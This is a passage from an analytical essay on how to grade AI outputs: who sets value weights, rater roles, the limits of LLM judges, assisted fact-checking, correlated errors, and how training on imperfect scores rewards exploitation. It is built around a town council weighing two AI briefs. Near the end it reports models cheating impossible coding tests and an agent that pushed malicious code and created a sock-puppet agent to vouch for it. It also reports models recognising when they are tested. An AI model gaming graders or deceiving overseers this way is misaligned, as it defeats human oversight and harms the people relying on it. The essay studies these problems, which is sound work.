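She is writing about a single decision-maker who is unsure what is right. She deliberately sets aside the question of who should decide, but her argument bears on that question. If the council has no agreed way to tell which weights are better, it can't justify handing the choice to an ideal evaluator by saying the evaluator would pick better ones. Even if one person did know the right weights, it wouldn't follow that the town had to obey that person, just as a resident who knows more about transport than the whole council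 has no authority to close a street.

Cox also explains why whoever decides shouldn't just pick the theory of fairness that seems most likely to be true. Suppose a councillor is 90% sure that headcount is fair, and thinks that, if so, choosing brief B would be a minor mistake. She gives a 10% chance to the view that cutting someone off from the pharmacy is a grave injustice. She might sensibly choose brief B, but to do so she has to compare the size of mistakes across the two theories, which may share no scale, just as two residents may not.

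Coyne's account of what raters are for offers a more direct way to decide who should choose. He distinguishes three roles. In *extension*, raters apply the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time for. In *evidence*, they help the designers find something out, which may be a fact or what a community thinks. In *authority*, their decision counts because of who they are, as a jury's does, and the designers have a reason to follow it even if they disagree. Each role calls for a different procedure:

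| Role | Whom to select | What to ask | How to check the answers | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the designers would | Which answer fits our policy? | Compare them with the designers' own answers | One yes or no is usually enough |
| Evidence about facts | People who know the subject | Is this true, given what you know? | See whether the raters agree | One yes or no is usually enough |
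| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would most people here find this offensive? | Don't treat disagreement as error | Keep the proportions |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | Should the system be allowed to produce this? | Don't treat disagreement as error | Whatever is fair; majority rule is a common starting point |

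In the high street example, a clerk who checks a brief against the council's style guide extends the council's judgement, and an engineer who checks the traffic count gives evidence. A panel of residents that sets the weights has authority if the council has agreed to accept its decision.

Some combinations defeat their own purpose. If the council dismissed panel members who disagreed with its officers, the panel would stop representing the town. Coyne also warns against what other philosophers call agency laundering, in which a company advertises its raters' independence while keeping control of the results. When something goes wrong, the raters seem partly to blame, though the company made the important decisions.

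Coyne recommends choosing the raters' role to suit the question, and using separate groups of raters where the questions differ. The evidence role suits questions such as whether a medicine dose is correct, while the authority role suits questions such as whether a chatbot should take sides in a political controversy. This leaves open how much each group's answers should count when the system has to trade one value against another. Coyne rightly suggests asking whether that decision, too, is a matter for extension, evidence or authority, but someone still has to answer that question.

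In practice, individual raters make many of these decisions. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf et al., 2025) calls raters' freedom to decide which answer is better "alignment discretion". In the paper's example, someone who feels tired and can't concentrate asks a chatbot for help. The chatbot should be accurate, refer people to experts and avoid alarming them. A rater who puts accuracy first may choose an answer that lists frightening diagnoses, while one who puts calm first may choose an answer that tells the user to relax and get some sleep. Both raters have followed the instructions, but a record of their choices won't show which principle each put first.

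Buyl and colleagues compare raters with judges, who also have to balance conflicting principles. Courts develop their interpretations slowly, one case at a time, and later courts can review and correct them. A rater makes thousands of small choices that nobody reviews, and training can then spread their effects across millions of conversations. In two widely used safety datasets, Buyl and colleagues found that raters had too much discretion and often used it arbitrarily. Reward models trained on people's choices could learn to balance the principles much as people did, but language models trained with those reward models didn't reliably do the same. Raters may therefore set weights without meaning to, and the language model may not follow those weights.

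### Who sets the weights now

For most widely used AI systems, the developer makes the main decisions. OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes it as a shared framework for training, evaluation and governance. Anthropic's constitution has a similar role for its Claude models. These documents make some priorities public, unlike a rubric with unstated weights, but each company writes its own document and decides when to change it.

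Some developers also ask the public. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of over 1,000 people worldwide about how the company's models should behave, and compares their views with the Model Spec. Respondents largely agreed with the Spec, and OpenAI changed parts of it in response to the disagreements. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* reports earlier pilot studies of about the same size. Other researchers have gone further with Collective Constitutional AI, in which an outside group chosen to be representative picks the principles that an AI applies.

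In Coyne's terms, OpenAI's survey is mainly evidence about what people think. It can show that a rule offends many of them, and OpenAI did act on some of what it learned, but the respondents couldn't require a change. Broad agreement with a document also doesn't settle how much weight to give people who disagree, particularly if a rule affects them most.

The main argument for letting developers choose the weights is that everyone then knows whom to blame for a harmful result. Coyne adds that companies have a legitimate interest in how their own products speak, so he would leave a chatbot's tone mostly to them. This argument weakens as the effects on other people grow. Owning a model, for example, gives a company no special claim to decide how much a parking bay in someone else's town is worth.

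Experts have a strong claim to settle questions of fact. A transport engineer can estimate how many minutes brief A would save and how many people would lose access to the pharmacy. She may also notice consequences that residents would miss. But if the council let her choose the weights, it would be relying on her values as well as her expertise.

Users know what they need and notice when a system fails them, but a system often affects people who don't use it. The council's briefs are for councillors, and the disabled residents may never read one. The passengers in Baum's self-driving car and the well-off students in the Pell Grant example are also users, and giving them what they want leaves others worse off.

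A representative panel has the best claim to speak for everyone affected, provided its members have time to learn the facts and the organisers agree in advance to respect its decision. But if one resident in ten is disabled, a random panel of twelve has about a 28% chance of including no disabled residents. Reserving places for them would fix that, but they could still lose every vote. As Coyne notes, majority rule is easier to accept when people who lose on one issue can expect to win on others. Disabled residents may not have that prospect, because they may be in the minority on every street in town.

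For the high street, the elected council has the strongest claim to set the weights, because residents can vote it out and it can consult engineers on the facts and a panel for advice. It should choose the weights before it sees the groups' scores. Otherwise, a councillor who already wants brief A could choose to weight groups by headcount to get that result. The council should also publish the weights, so that a disabled resident who loses by 6.0 to 5.0 can see that her group counted for a tenth of the total and campaign to change that. People in a hundred countries who use a company's chatbot can't vote the company out, and a survey of 1,000 people doesn't give them that power.

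## How can a verdict that nobody will ever give be estimated and trained on?

Even after the council chooses its judges and publishes its weights, it won't have the ideal verdict, because no judge has unlimited time. It has to estimate that verdict from judgements that people or machines can give. Each method relies on an assumption about how those judgements relate to the ideal one.

### Long reviews of a few outputs

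The most direct method is to review a small sample carefully. Suppose the council receives 2,000 AI briefs a year. An LLM judge scores them all, and its average is 7.2. A panel then spends a week on each of 50 briefs picked at random, and scores them 1.1 points lower on average than the judge did. The council can correct the judge's average to 7.2 − 1.1 = 6.1.

Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. On average, it gives the score the panel would have given all 2,000 briefs. It also estimates the ideal verdict if a week's review is, on average, as good as an unlimited one.

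The judge saves less of the panel's work than one might hope. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, studied outputs that either pass or fail. Let *ρ* be the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the gold labels. With any number of free verdicts from the judge, each gold label is worth at most

1 / (1 − *ρ*²)

gold labels used alone. A correlation of 0.5, for example, makes 50 gold labels worth at most about 67.

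The paper's main theorem covers a judge that agrees with the gold labels at least half the time but is no more accurate than the model it grades, meaning that its rate of agreement is no higher than the share of the model's outputs that deserve to pass. In that case *ρ*² is at most one half, so correcting the judge's bias can reduce the number of gold labels needed by at most half.

For example, if 90 of 100 briefs are good, a judge that passes everything agrees with the gold labels 90 times but is useless. A better judge with the same accuracy might fail all ten bad briefs and ten good ones. Then *ρ*² is 4/9, and each gold label is as informative as 1.8 gold labels without the judge. Half of this judge's rejections are mistakes, so the council still needs people to identify them.

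Dorner and colleagues found even smaller savings in practice. On two standard tests, savings of more than half were rare and appeared only when leading models judged much weaker ones. They also showed that on yes-or-no questions a judge can rank models better than itself in exactly the reverse order. This happens when every model is right wherever the judge is right, because the models then differ only on questions the judge gets wrong, and the judge marks their correct answers to those questions as errors.

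The theorem does not apply when checking is much easier than doing the work. A judge that only has to compare a traffic count with a survey may be far more accurate than the model that wrote the brief, and could then save more labels.

A larger problem for the idealised evaluator is that nobody has gold labels for its verdict. The theorem is about making existing gold labels go further, so it doesn't help when there are none to double. The panel's verdicts are gold labels for what this panel concludes in a week. Correcting the judge against them removes its bias relative to the panel, but not any bias the panel has relative to the ideal evaluator.

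de Wynter (2026), in *Algorithmically Establishing Trust in Evaluators*, offers a test that needs no labels. For each item, the judge has to produce a similar item with a label. It then faces one of two randomly chosen challenges, which check either that the new item has the same structure as the original or that it gets the same result on every criterion. A judge that doesn't know how to label the items survives *r* rounds with probability (1/4)^*r*, or about 1.6% after three rounds.

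The proof assumes that the correct label comes from applying a rubric and then an aggregation rule. If nobody knows the true rubric, users can supply their own, but the guarantee then covers only that rubric. The council could learn whether a judge can apply the council's criteria, but not whether an idealised evaluator would have chosen them.

### Watching a verdict change

The council could ask for scores at several points and extrapolate from them, rather than treating the week-long review as final. In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) asked people to answer estimation questions, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg, and to judge whether politicians' statements were true. The Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research centre that published the work, reports that people gave better answers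 when they had more time to think and do research. The researchers then compared algorithms for predicting these slower judgements, hoping that people's quick guesses would help.

In the high street example, raters might give brief A an average score of 7 after twenty minutes, 6 after a day, 5.5 after a week and 5.25 after a month. Each drop is half the size of the last, so if the pattern continues, the score will settle at 5.

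This assumes that later discoveries will resemble earlier ones. The drops so far might come from raters finding wrong figures, quickly at first and then more slowly. In the third month somebody might discover that the council's survey counted traffic on the wrong street, which nobody could have predicted from the first four scores. A smooth average can also hide two groups of raters whose scores are moving apart.

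The whale has a known weight, so the researchers could check that slower answers were more accurate. When raters compare the merits of buses and parking, a series of scores can't show whether changes in their opinions over time bring them closer to a correct verdict.

### Giving the grader the answer

Another way to imitate a better-informed judge is to give an ordinary judge the extra information. In *Graders Should Cheat*, Zhou, Arnold and colleagues (2025) gave LLM judges material that the models being tested did not see, such as a worked solution, a description of an image or guidelines for a particular question.

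The extra material helped the judge a good deal. On RewardBench, a test of whether a judge picks the response that people prefer, guidelines raised the accuracy of Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, from 88.1% to 94.4%. On Vibe-Eval, a set of questions about images, the extra material more than doubled the correlation between the judge's scores and the average of five people's scores. The judge then matched that average better than a single human grader did. Reference answers helped most. On olympiad-level mathematics, the judge's marks correlated at over 0.7 with those of human experts.

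Some biases remained. On Vibe-Eval, the judge's error rate from favouring long answers fell only from 73.3% to 63.6%. Its error rate from favouring its own answers was 43.3% without the extra material and 45.5% with it.

The method assumes that the reference is correct and covers what matters. This assumption is often reasonable in mathematics, though Chandra and colleagues' physics specialists had to correct some of their own solutions. For the high street, the council can give a judge the survey, but it has no worked solution to the choice between buses and parking. If someone wrote one, a judge who used it would only be repeating that person's opinion.

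Guidelines raise a similar problem. For much of RewardBench, Zhou and colleagues had a model derive the guidelines from 20 human-rated responses in each category. This is a sensible way to teach a judge what those raters like, but if they were hurried or liked padding, the guidelines may reflect that too.

### Helping people check

AI can also help human raters directly. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Human-AI Complementarity* on 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to users. Carefully chosen raters had already labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate. The researchers built an AI fact-checker that searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times per sentence, took the most common verdict, and measured confidence by the share of runs that agreed with that verdict.

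The AI was right 87.7% of the time. Online workers not selected for fact-checking skill were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the human majority was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Using the human verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

Jain and colleagues then gave people different parts of the AI's work on the uncertain sentences. Only one version significantly improved on unaided raters, and it showed just the search results and selected quotations. These are the results for individual raters:

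| | AI's verdict was right | AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |

Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts raised people's accuracy to 86% when the AI was right. When it was wrong, they relied on it too much and did significantly worse than they would have alone. Showing them two AI arguments for opposite verdicts, a very short form of debate, avoided this but also didn't help when the AI was right.

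With majority votes from people who saw only the evidence, the combined system reached 91.3%. Practice may explain part of the improvement over 89.3%, since the 91.3% came from a later round that experienced raters could join. In a later experiment, the combined system reached 90.3% with votes from practised raters who had no help. By then the evidence no longer gave a significant benefit, and showing people the AI's full output, including its verdicts and confidence, made them less accurate.

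Using this as an estimate of the ideal verdict assumes that the AI can identify when it is likely to be wrong, and that people don't make the same mistakes. Jain and colleagues could check both assumptions because they had labels. *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk on assisted rating, explains that such tests are difficult to set up because they need real tasks that people can't judge unaided, but for which somebody still has a way of knowing the right answer. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having non-experts judge work that experts can check. Another solution is to use finished research whose results came out after the AI's training data ends.

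### Testing only where experts agree

Baig and colleagues had no answer key for AI safety research proposals, so they looked for cases on which experienced researchers agreed. Two pairs from a group of ten researchers scored each of 135 AI-written proposals from 1 to 5, before and after discussing it.

Baig and colleagues measured agreement by comparing each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair. The preferences matched 53% of the time before discussion and 49% after, both close to chance. But when researchers reported strong confidence after discussion, agreement was 68%. The benchmark, TASTE, keeps only these high-confidence preferences, and only when the two scores differ by at least two points. Baig and colleagues estimate that another expert would agree with the preferences on its 92 pairs 77% of the time.

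The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose the experts' preferred proposal 60% of the time, while the other models scored close to chance. Fable 5 scored 48% at its lowest reasoning effort, so more reasoning seems to have helped.

Filtering makes the labels more reliable but discards most of the judgements. Only 65 of 353 comparisons between proposals for the same question were made with strong confidence after discussion. The researchers attributed 17% of disagreements to a misreading and 9% to ignorance of earlier work. Another 23% came from different expectations, such as how well a technique would carry over to new cases, and 21% from giving different weights to importance, tractability and novelty.

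An idealised evaluator would presumably clear up the misreadings. Her verdict would be hardest to predict in disputes about weights, and a test made up of agreed cases provides little evidence about those disputes. A model that gives most weight to novelty and one that gives most weight to tractability may both choose correctly whenever a proposal is clearly better in every respect, and so get the same score on the benchmark. They would still recommend different research whenever the two qualities conflict. Using the benchmark to predict the ideal verdict on contested cases assumes that skill on the easy ones carries over.

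The filter can't remove mistakes that the experts share, either. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, a substance that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed carried light. A benchmark built from judgements that physicists confidently agreed on in 1880 would have rewarded answers that assumed the aether existed.

### Expensive to check, or impossible to settle

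People call work "hard to verify" for reasons that have little in common. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* proposes that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and lists several properties that make a task verifiable. Two of them are that everyone agrees on what a good solution is and that checking one takes seconds, and a task can easily have one without the other.

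| Why the work is hard to check | Example | What more checking can do |
|---|---|---|
| Checking takes a long time | Finding every wrong figure in a 400-page transport study | Settle the matter, at a cost |
| The result comes later | Forecasting shop sales after a closure | Improve the forecast; waiting settles it only for the plan the town adopts |
| The checker lacks the skill | Finding a flaw in an unfamiliar traffic model | Settle it, if the checker gets training or help |
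| Nobody can safely observe the result | Predicting whether a powerful AI would misbehave once people relied on it | Provide indirect evidence |
| People disagree about what counts as good | Trading minutes on a bus for parking bays | Show where people differ, but not who should prevail |

Long reviews, reference solutions and AI help work best when raters lack time or skill. With enough money, the council could find every wrong figure in the transport study, so a cheaper method can be judged by how many of those errors it finds. The last row has no such list of errors to find, but once the council has set its weights, raters can estimate what follows from them.

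### Errors that point the same way

If the methods' errors were unrelated, the council could use several methods and let the errors cancel out. Bowkis and colleagues argue that we can't rely on this when human judgement is systematically flawed. They discuss a plan for AI agents to do the research used to decide whether the next AI is safe, but most of their argument applies to any work where human judgement has the same kind of flaw.

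Because training favours the mistakes that reviewers overlook, a second review by similar people won't catch many of them. The AI may also make mistakes that no human would think to look for. In one example, an AI researcher names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model under test.

Errors can also recur across many pieces of work. Copies of one AI share their training, reviewers share blind spots, and research papers share assumptions. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a system is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. If all ten depend on one assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, the chance is at least 5%. Even if every paper states its own uncertainty correctly, a reader who combines them as if their errors were independent will underestimate the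 chance that all ten are wrong.

The same thing limits what a council gains from more judges. If the errors of any two judges have a correlation of *c*, then *n* judges are worth

*n* / (1 + *c*(*n* − 1))

independent ones. When *c* is 0.3, ten judges are worth 2.7 and a hundred are worth 3.3, which is about the most that any number can be worth. An error that every judge shares in full doesn't shrink at all.

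Science has recovered from many shared errors because later experiments exposed them. Bowkis and colleagues think this is much less reassuring for AI safety, where people might discover an assessment was wrong only after releasing a dangerous system. The council is better placed because it can reopen a street, although it might not learn which judgement in the brief was wrong.

Splitting a question into smaller ones, as HCH and debate do, can help if the smaller questions are easier to judge. But some of them, such as how much one experiment should count, will still need judgement. Existing schemes also have no good way to combine uncertain answers whose errors are related. The main alternative is to train an AI on similar tasks that people can check and hope it does equally well on the ones they can't. But someone would have to grade those harder tasks to find out whether it does.

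### What training does to an estimate

An estimate that is good enough for comparing existing briefs may be a bad thing to train on. Write the estimated score of an output as

estimate = ideal verdict + error

A system that searches for the output with the highest estimated score will find outputs that are good, outputs that the estimate overrates, and especially outputs that are both. The more outputs it searches, the more the estimate tends to overrate the one it selects.

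In this invented example, the ideal verdicts and the errors are independent, and each follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In the last column, the judge also overrates one brief in every 10,000 by 20 points, regardless of its quality.

| Briefs searched | Estimated score of the winner | Its ideal score | Its ideal score if the judge also has the rare flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
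| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 1.8 |

Without the flaw, a larger search still finds better briefs, even though half of the winner's apparent quality is error. With the flaw, a search of a million briefs will almost certainly find some that exploit it, and the winner is worse than the winner of a search of a thousand. A council that tested the judge on 50 ordinary briefs would probably miss the flaw.

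Training makes outputs that scored well more likely, which has a similar effect to choosing one brief from a million by score. It may also teach the model a general way to earn undeserved marks. This is one reason training usually penalises the model for moving too far from the original. Wen and colleagues saw the effect in practice when training raised people's approval of wrong answers. As a more recent sign of it, Bowkis and colleagues cite Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which by default tried to cheat the tests on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time.

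The correction from a small sample can therefore go out of date. The panel may have measured a 1.1-point bias in the judge on briefs from before training, but the bias may be 3 points afterwards. The council would need new long reviews of the trained model's briefs, and should keep those reviews out of the training data. If the judge's scores keep rising while the panel's stay level, further training is mostly teaching the model to write what the judge overrates.

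### Should an AI aim at the grade?

Some alignment researchers make the stronger objection that it is a mistake to build an AI whose goal is a high grade, even from an idealised evaluator. Such an AI looks for a brief that the evaluator would rate highly, and one that would fool her serves that goal as well as a good one. It doesn't need to tamper with anyone, since she may exist only as a definition. Making her wiser removes some of the ways to fool her, but the AI still has a reason to look for the others.

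They compare a child who cares about working hard with one who cares about doing whatever his mother would judge to be hard work. The second child has a motive to learn what deceives her. The first may have a slightly wrong idea of hard work, but he isn't looking for flaws in it.

The objection applies to an AI that aims at grades, as an approval-directed agent does, but not to all use of grades in training. Rewarding a child for good work might teach him to care about the work, and rewarding an AI might likewise give it some goal other than the reward.

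Critics of the objection reply that somebody still has to give the AI the right goal, and that people's mistakes can spoil this too. For example, a trainer who wants an AI to make diamonds might reward it for a picture that she mistakes for a real diamond. The AI may then come to value pictures of diamonds, and it would pursue that wrong goal as hard as another AI would pursue a grade. The critics add that an evaluator only has to be good enough that the AI can't find her remaining errors. They also argue that having an AI consider three plans instead of millions helps little unless we know how it came up with those three.

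The defenders answer that a goal can be somewhat wrong without leading to disaster, whereas an AI that searches for an evaluator's worst error needs to find only one. They accept that the danger is smaller when the AI can choose from only a few simple actions. But a written brief can contain almost any argument, so an AI that writes briefs has a very large number of options to search.

The two sides disagree mostly about whether it is harder to build an evaluator that a capable AI can't fool or to give the AI a good goal directly. The objection seems right that a wiser evaluator is not enough to make an AI honest. But it is a weaker argument for abandoning careful grading, because developers would still need that grading to find out whether an AI that supposedly cared about good briefs was writing them.

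Christiano, who proposed approval-directed agents and helped to invent RLHF, said in lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he put it at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. According to *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), the concern is that training rewards AI for getting a high score rather than for really helping people, and that AI systems are learning to game the grading. Christiano's example was a safety evaluation in which an agent running on Claude posted malicious code to a public site. When a human maintainer stood in its way, it set up a second agent that posed as an ordinary user and vouched for the code.

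In *Paul Christiano*, an interview published the same month (Patel, 2026), he says he still expects better graders to help for the next few generations of models. But he doesn't think any single current approach has a better than even chance of keeping a superintelligence under control.

*Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that Christiano also warned that AI systems can notice when people are testing them and adjust to what they think the evaluator wants. This threatens even long reviews, which work only if the sampled briefs are like the rest. If a model can tell which briefs will get a week's scrutiny and which two minutes, it can take care over the first kind alone. The panel could then judge all 50 of its briefs perfectly and still give the council the wrong estimate for the other 1,950.

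## Can AI be graded without an ideal evaluator?

An ideal verdict is hard to estimate, and the estimate becomes less reliable once a model is trained on it. The council may not need such a verdict. It could instead compare briefs directly, judge them by the standards of a job, publish the full range of opinions, or wait and measure the results.

### Comparing without an ideal

In *The Idea of Justice*, the economist Amartya Sen criticised political philosophers for trying to describe a perfectly just society before asking how to improve existing ones. He thought such a description was neither necessary nor sufficient for choosing between real options. Knowing that the *Mona Lisa* is the best painting doesn't help someone choose between a Picasso and a Dalí. And people could campaign against slavery without agreeing on what perfect justice would look like.

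We also cannot just prefer whatever most resembles the ideal. A person who likes red wine best may prefer white wine to a mixture of the two, even though the mixture is closer to red. Similarly, a perfect brief would carry no warnings about doubtful figures, because it would have no doubtful figures. Deleting the warnings from a flawed brief makes it more like the perfect one, but also makes it worse.

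Pattison (2025), in *The Non-Ideal Turn in AI Alignment*, applies this approach to models trained on people's preferences. A rater comparing two answers only has to decide which is better or less harmful, without being told what a perfect answer would be. Developers also have testers provoke a model into behaving badly, then train it away from that behaviour. Pattison likens this to climbing out of a pit, which is possible by many routes without knowing where the highest mountain is.

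Pattison contrasts this with earlier attempts to make software fair by copying an ideal. In a perfectly just world, race would be irrelevant to how a model scored anyone, so some developers removed race from their data. Other details, such as names and postcodes, still indicated race, and the developers found it harder to detect and correct the bias without the data they had removed.

Critics of Sen reply that a comparison still requires some idea of what counts as better. Sen (2008), in a lecture also called *The Idea of Justice*, pointed out that knowing Everest is the tallest mountain doesn't help anyone compare Kilimanjaro with Mount McKinley. A review of his book in La Vie des idées answers that everyone knows how to measure a mountain, whereas people who argue about justice disagree about whether the measure should be liberty, collective happiness or something else. Hinsch (2011) goes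 further, arguing that we can't understand what it means to advance justice without some idea of what ideal justice requires. Robeyns (2010), in *Are transcendental theories of justice redundant?*, thinks that people trying to make society more just need both kinds of theory, though she agrees that philosophers should focus less on the ideal kind.

Sen's argument holds despite the point about mountains, because a measure isn't an ideal. To find the taller of two mountains, we need to know what height is, but we don't need to know which peak is the highest of all. Sen expects people to argue about measures in public, but he doesn't expect them to settle on one. In his best-known example, three children quarrel over a flute. Anne is the only one who can play it, Bob has no other toys, and Carla made it. An impartial person could defend any of the three claims, so impartiality doesn't decide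 who gets the flute.

People with different principles often agree on which of two options is better. Sen's example is the 2003 invasion of Iraq. One critic might object that the United Nations had not agreed to it, and another that the evidence about weapons was poor. Both can conclude that the invasion was a mistake without deciding whose reason matters more. When principles lead to opposite conclusions, Sen is content to leave the options unranked.

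Preference training follows only part of this advice. A reward model gives every answer a number, so it ranks every pair, including those that Sen would leave unranked. Developers also can't tell where to stop just by moving away from bad answers. Pattison reports that models stop answering when they are trained to avoid harm for too many rounds, and takes this as evidence that they aren't pursuing an ideal of justice. It is also evidence that avoiding harm is an incomplete guide to improving a model, since few people want an assistant that doesn't answer.

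Sen's argument is about perfect options, whereas an idealised evaluator is a perfect judge. A rater can compare two briefs without an ideal and still be mistaken, for example if she prefers brief A because she didn't notice that its traffic count was wrong. But we can also compare judges without an ideal. A rater who has opened the survey is better placed than one who hasn't, and we can know this without describing a rater who knows everything. The council can keep improving its raters until it has to choose between improvements, such as a month on the bus or a month in the pharmacy. If those lead to different verdicts, comparing the raters may not show which one to trust.

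Sen does use an ideal judge, Adam Smith's impartial spectator, but mainly to ask what someone from far away would say about a local belief or custom. The question helps people notice objections that nobody around them would raise. Sen doesn't expect it to have a single answer, so nobody has to estimate the spectator's score.

### Standards for the job

In preference training, the instructions given to raters usually set the direction. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that raters typically judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, rather than report what they would want as users. The researchers conclude that this training already teaches models the standards of a role, although developers describe it as learning preferences. They think an AI assistant should meet the standards of a good assistant, and that everyone with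 a stake in those standards should help set them.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that preferences can be the target because preferences change, and people often adapt them to whatever is available. More information helps someone who has misunderstood her options, but not someone whose values change for reasons other than learning, since neither her old preferences nor her new ones are better informed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also consider Firth's ideal observer and Yudkowsky's extrapolated humanity, but find it far from clear how anyone would put such abstract principles into practice.

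A good assistant is easier to describe than an ideal evaluator. On one account, the assistant admits that it may not know what the user wants, and it respects both her values and other people's. When a choice is hard, it helps her understand the options without pretending to know which is best.

The people affected by each kind of system would negotiate its standards. A self-driving car, for example, should follow the rules of the road even if its passenger is in a hurry. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect people to agree on such rules more easily than on a scale for ranking every possible outcome. The rules need not follow the majority's wishes. Most users might enjoy an AI that could reproduce copyrighted stories, but the agreement could let copyright holders veto this.

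Such an agreement also has to be fair. Fairness might require only that everyone gains compared with a fair starting point. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour the more demanding requirement that developers be able to justify the standards to each person on grounds nobody could reasonably reject. If people can't agree, or their agreement leaves gaps, an AI could follow the norms they *would* agree on.

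This can bring the idealised judge back. A shopkeeper may reject a standard because she is wrong about how her customers travel. To call her rejection unreasonable, we have to imagine what she would accept if she knew the facts and bargained fairly. The council would then need to specify a group of idealised negotiators, including how much they know and how long they talk. Those negotiators might not agree either. Sen applies his flute example to this test and thinks none of the children's claims is easy to dismiss.

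An actual agreement depends much less on imagined people. If councillors, shopkeepers and disabled residents meet and sign a page of rules for briefs, the rules have authority because those people accepted them. Imagined agreement is needed only to fill gaps, such as whether a rule about "residents" covers people who work in the town but live elsewhere. But the most powerful group may get the rules it wants, so someone still has to judge whether the negotiation was fair.

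Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see no great loss if each party uses its own AI system when the system has little effect on outsiders. This works better for briefs than for the high street, because the shopkeepers and the bus users can each commission a brief that meets their own standards, but they have to share the street.

### Publishing the spread

People who accept the same standard may still apply it differently. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, divide disagreements between raters into noise, which comes from mistakes or unclear instructions, and signal, which comes from the raters' own beliefs and experiences. If two raters count how often the name Susan appears in a document and get different totals, at least one has made a mistake. But they may disagree about whether a remark is sexist even when both understand the task.

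Forcing raters to agree can also make their labels less useful. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of researchers who worked hard to get consistent labels for violence on television. Their raters came to agree, but they put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime drama *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would have done.

Publishing every rater's verdict can change which model a benchmark's readers choose. Suppose two AI systems both average 6 out of 10. One gets a 6 from everybody, while the other gets a 9 from half the raters and a 3 from the rest. Someone choosing an assistant for herself might try the second, because she could be one of the people who love it. A council that needs a system for all its staff might prefer the first. Neither could see this difference from the averages. The full spread also lets readers choose between a mean, a median and a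 majority vote.

But a chatbot has to send one reply, so someone still has to choose a rule for turning the raters' views into that reply. The chatbot could give the most common view, pick a view at random in proportion to its support, or describe the competing views without recommending any. If 60% of raters preferred brief A's plan, a chatbot that picked at random would recommend that plan to about six in ten councils and the other plan to the rest, even if their high streets were identical.

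Publishing the spread requires a little idealisation too. If three raters in ten don't notice that the traffic count is wrong, the council shouldn't report their approval as a legitimate point of view. Kraus and Kroll recommend running a small pilot study and checking whether clearer instructions would remove the disagreement. This amounts to estimating what raters would say if they understood the task and paid attention. It involves far less idealisation than imagining they had unlimited time, but it still requires a judgement about which verdicts should count.

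### Waiting for the results

Some results can be checked without a rater. For example, a proof checker is a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps by fixed rules. If the checker is sound, an AI can't get an invalid proof accepted by writing confidently, and whether anyone likes the proof doesn't affect the result.

People still have to decide what the AI should prove. Suppose a company wants a program that sorts lists, and asks for a proof that the output is always in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list would pass, because an empty list has nothing out of order. The company should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input. The proof checker can't detect that omission, because it only tests the proof against the written statement. It also can't judge whether a theorem was worth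 proving.

The council can also measure a brief's effects. It could give each councillor one of the two briefs at random and test how well they understood it, which would take an evening. It could also close the street for six months and record bus times, shop sales and trips to the pharmacy. The council would learn little from one trial about the AI that wrote the brief, since good advice sometimes turns out badly. But if a hundred towns agreed to be randomly assigned one of two AI systems to write their briefs, luck would mostly even out, and they could compare the average results.

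The towns would have to decide which results to compare. Speed alone is a bad target, because a bus that never stopped for passengers would score well on it. Sen argues that we should look at what people are able to do, not only at their possessions or their happiness. Suppose the closure stops some disabled residents from reaching the pharmacy, but their neighbours collect their prescriptions and a survey finds the residents as content as before. They have still lost the ability to go themselves, and a council that measured only satisfaction would miss that loss.

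Sen also distinguishes an end result from an outcome that includes how that result came about. A candidate, for example, may want to win an election fairly, not just win it. The council likewise has to decide whether a plan's success still counts in a brief's favour if the AI misled councillors into choosing the plan.

A council that tried to avoid these choices by counting every effect on everyone would need something like Firth's omniscient observer to count the effects and then weigh them against one another. If the council instead names a few measurements and a date, it needs only people to collect the figures.

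### On the high street

Direct comparison makes it easier to decide whether a revision, such as correcting the traffic count in brief A, is an improvement. It may still not determine how the corrected brief A ranks against brief B.

Agreed standards make it easier to decide whether to send a brief back, because the council doesn't have to take sides on the plan. Suppose the rules require every figure to match its source and every brief to name the people who would lose from its plan. Brief A fails because its traffic count doesn't match its source. Brief B fails too if it doesn't mention the bus passengers whose journeys would stay slow for most of the day. If the council also adopted Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' idea of a good assistant, either brief might lose marks for recommending one plan too firmly, so the council should decide in advance whether it wants a recommendation or only a description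 of the options.

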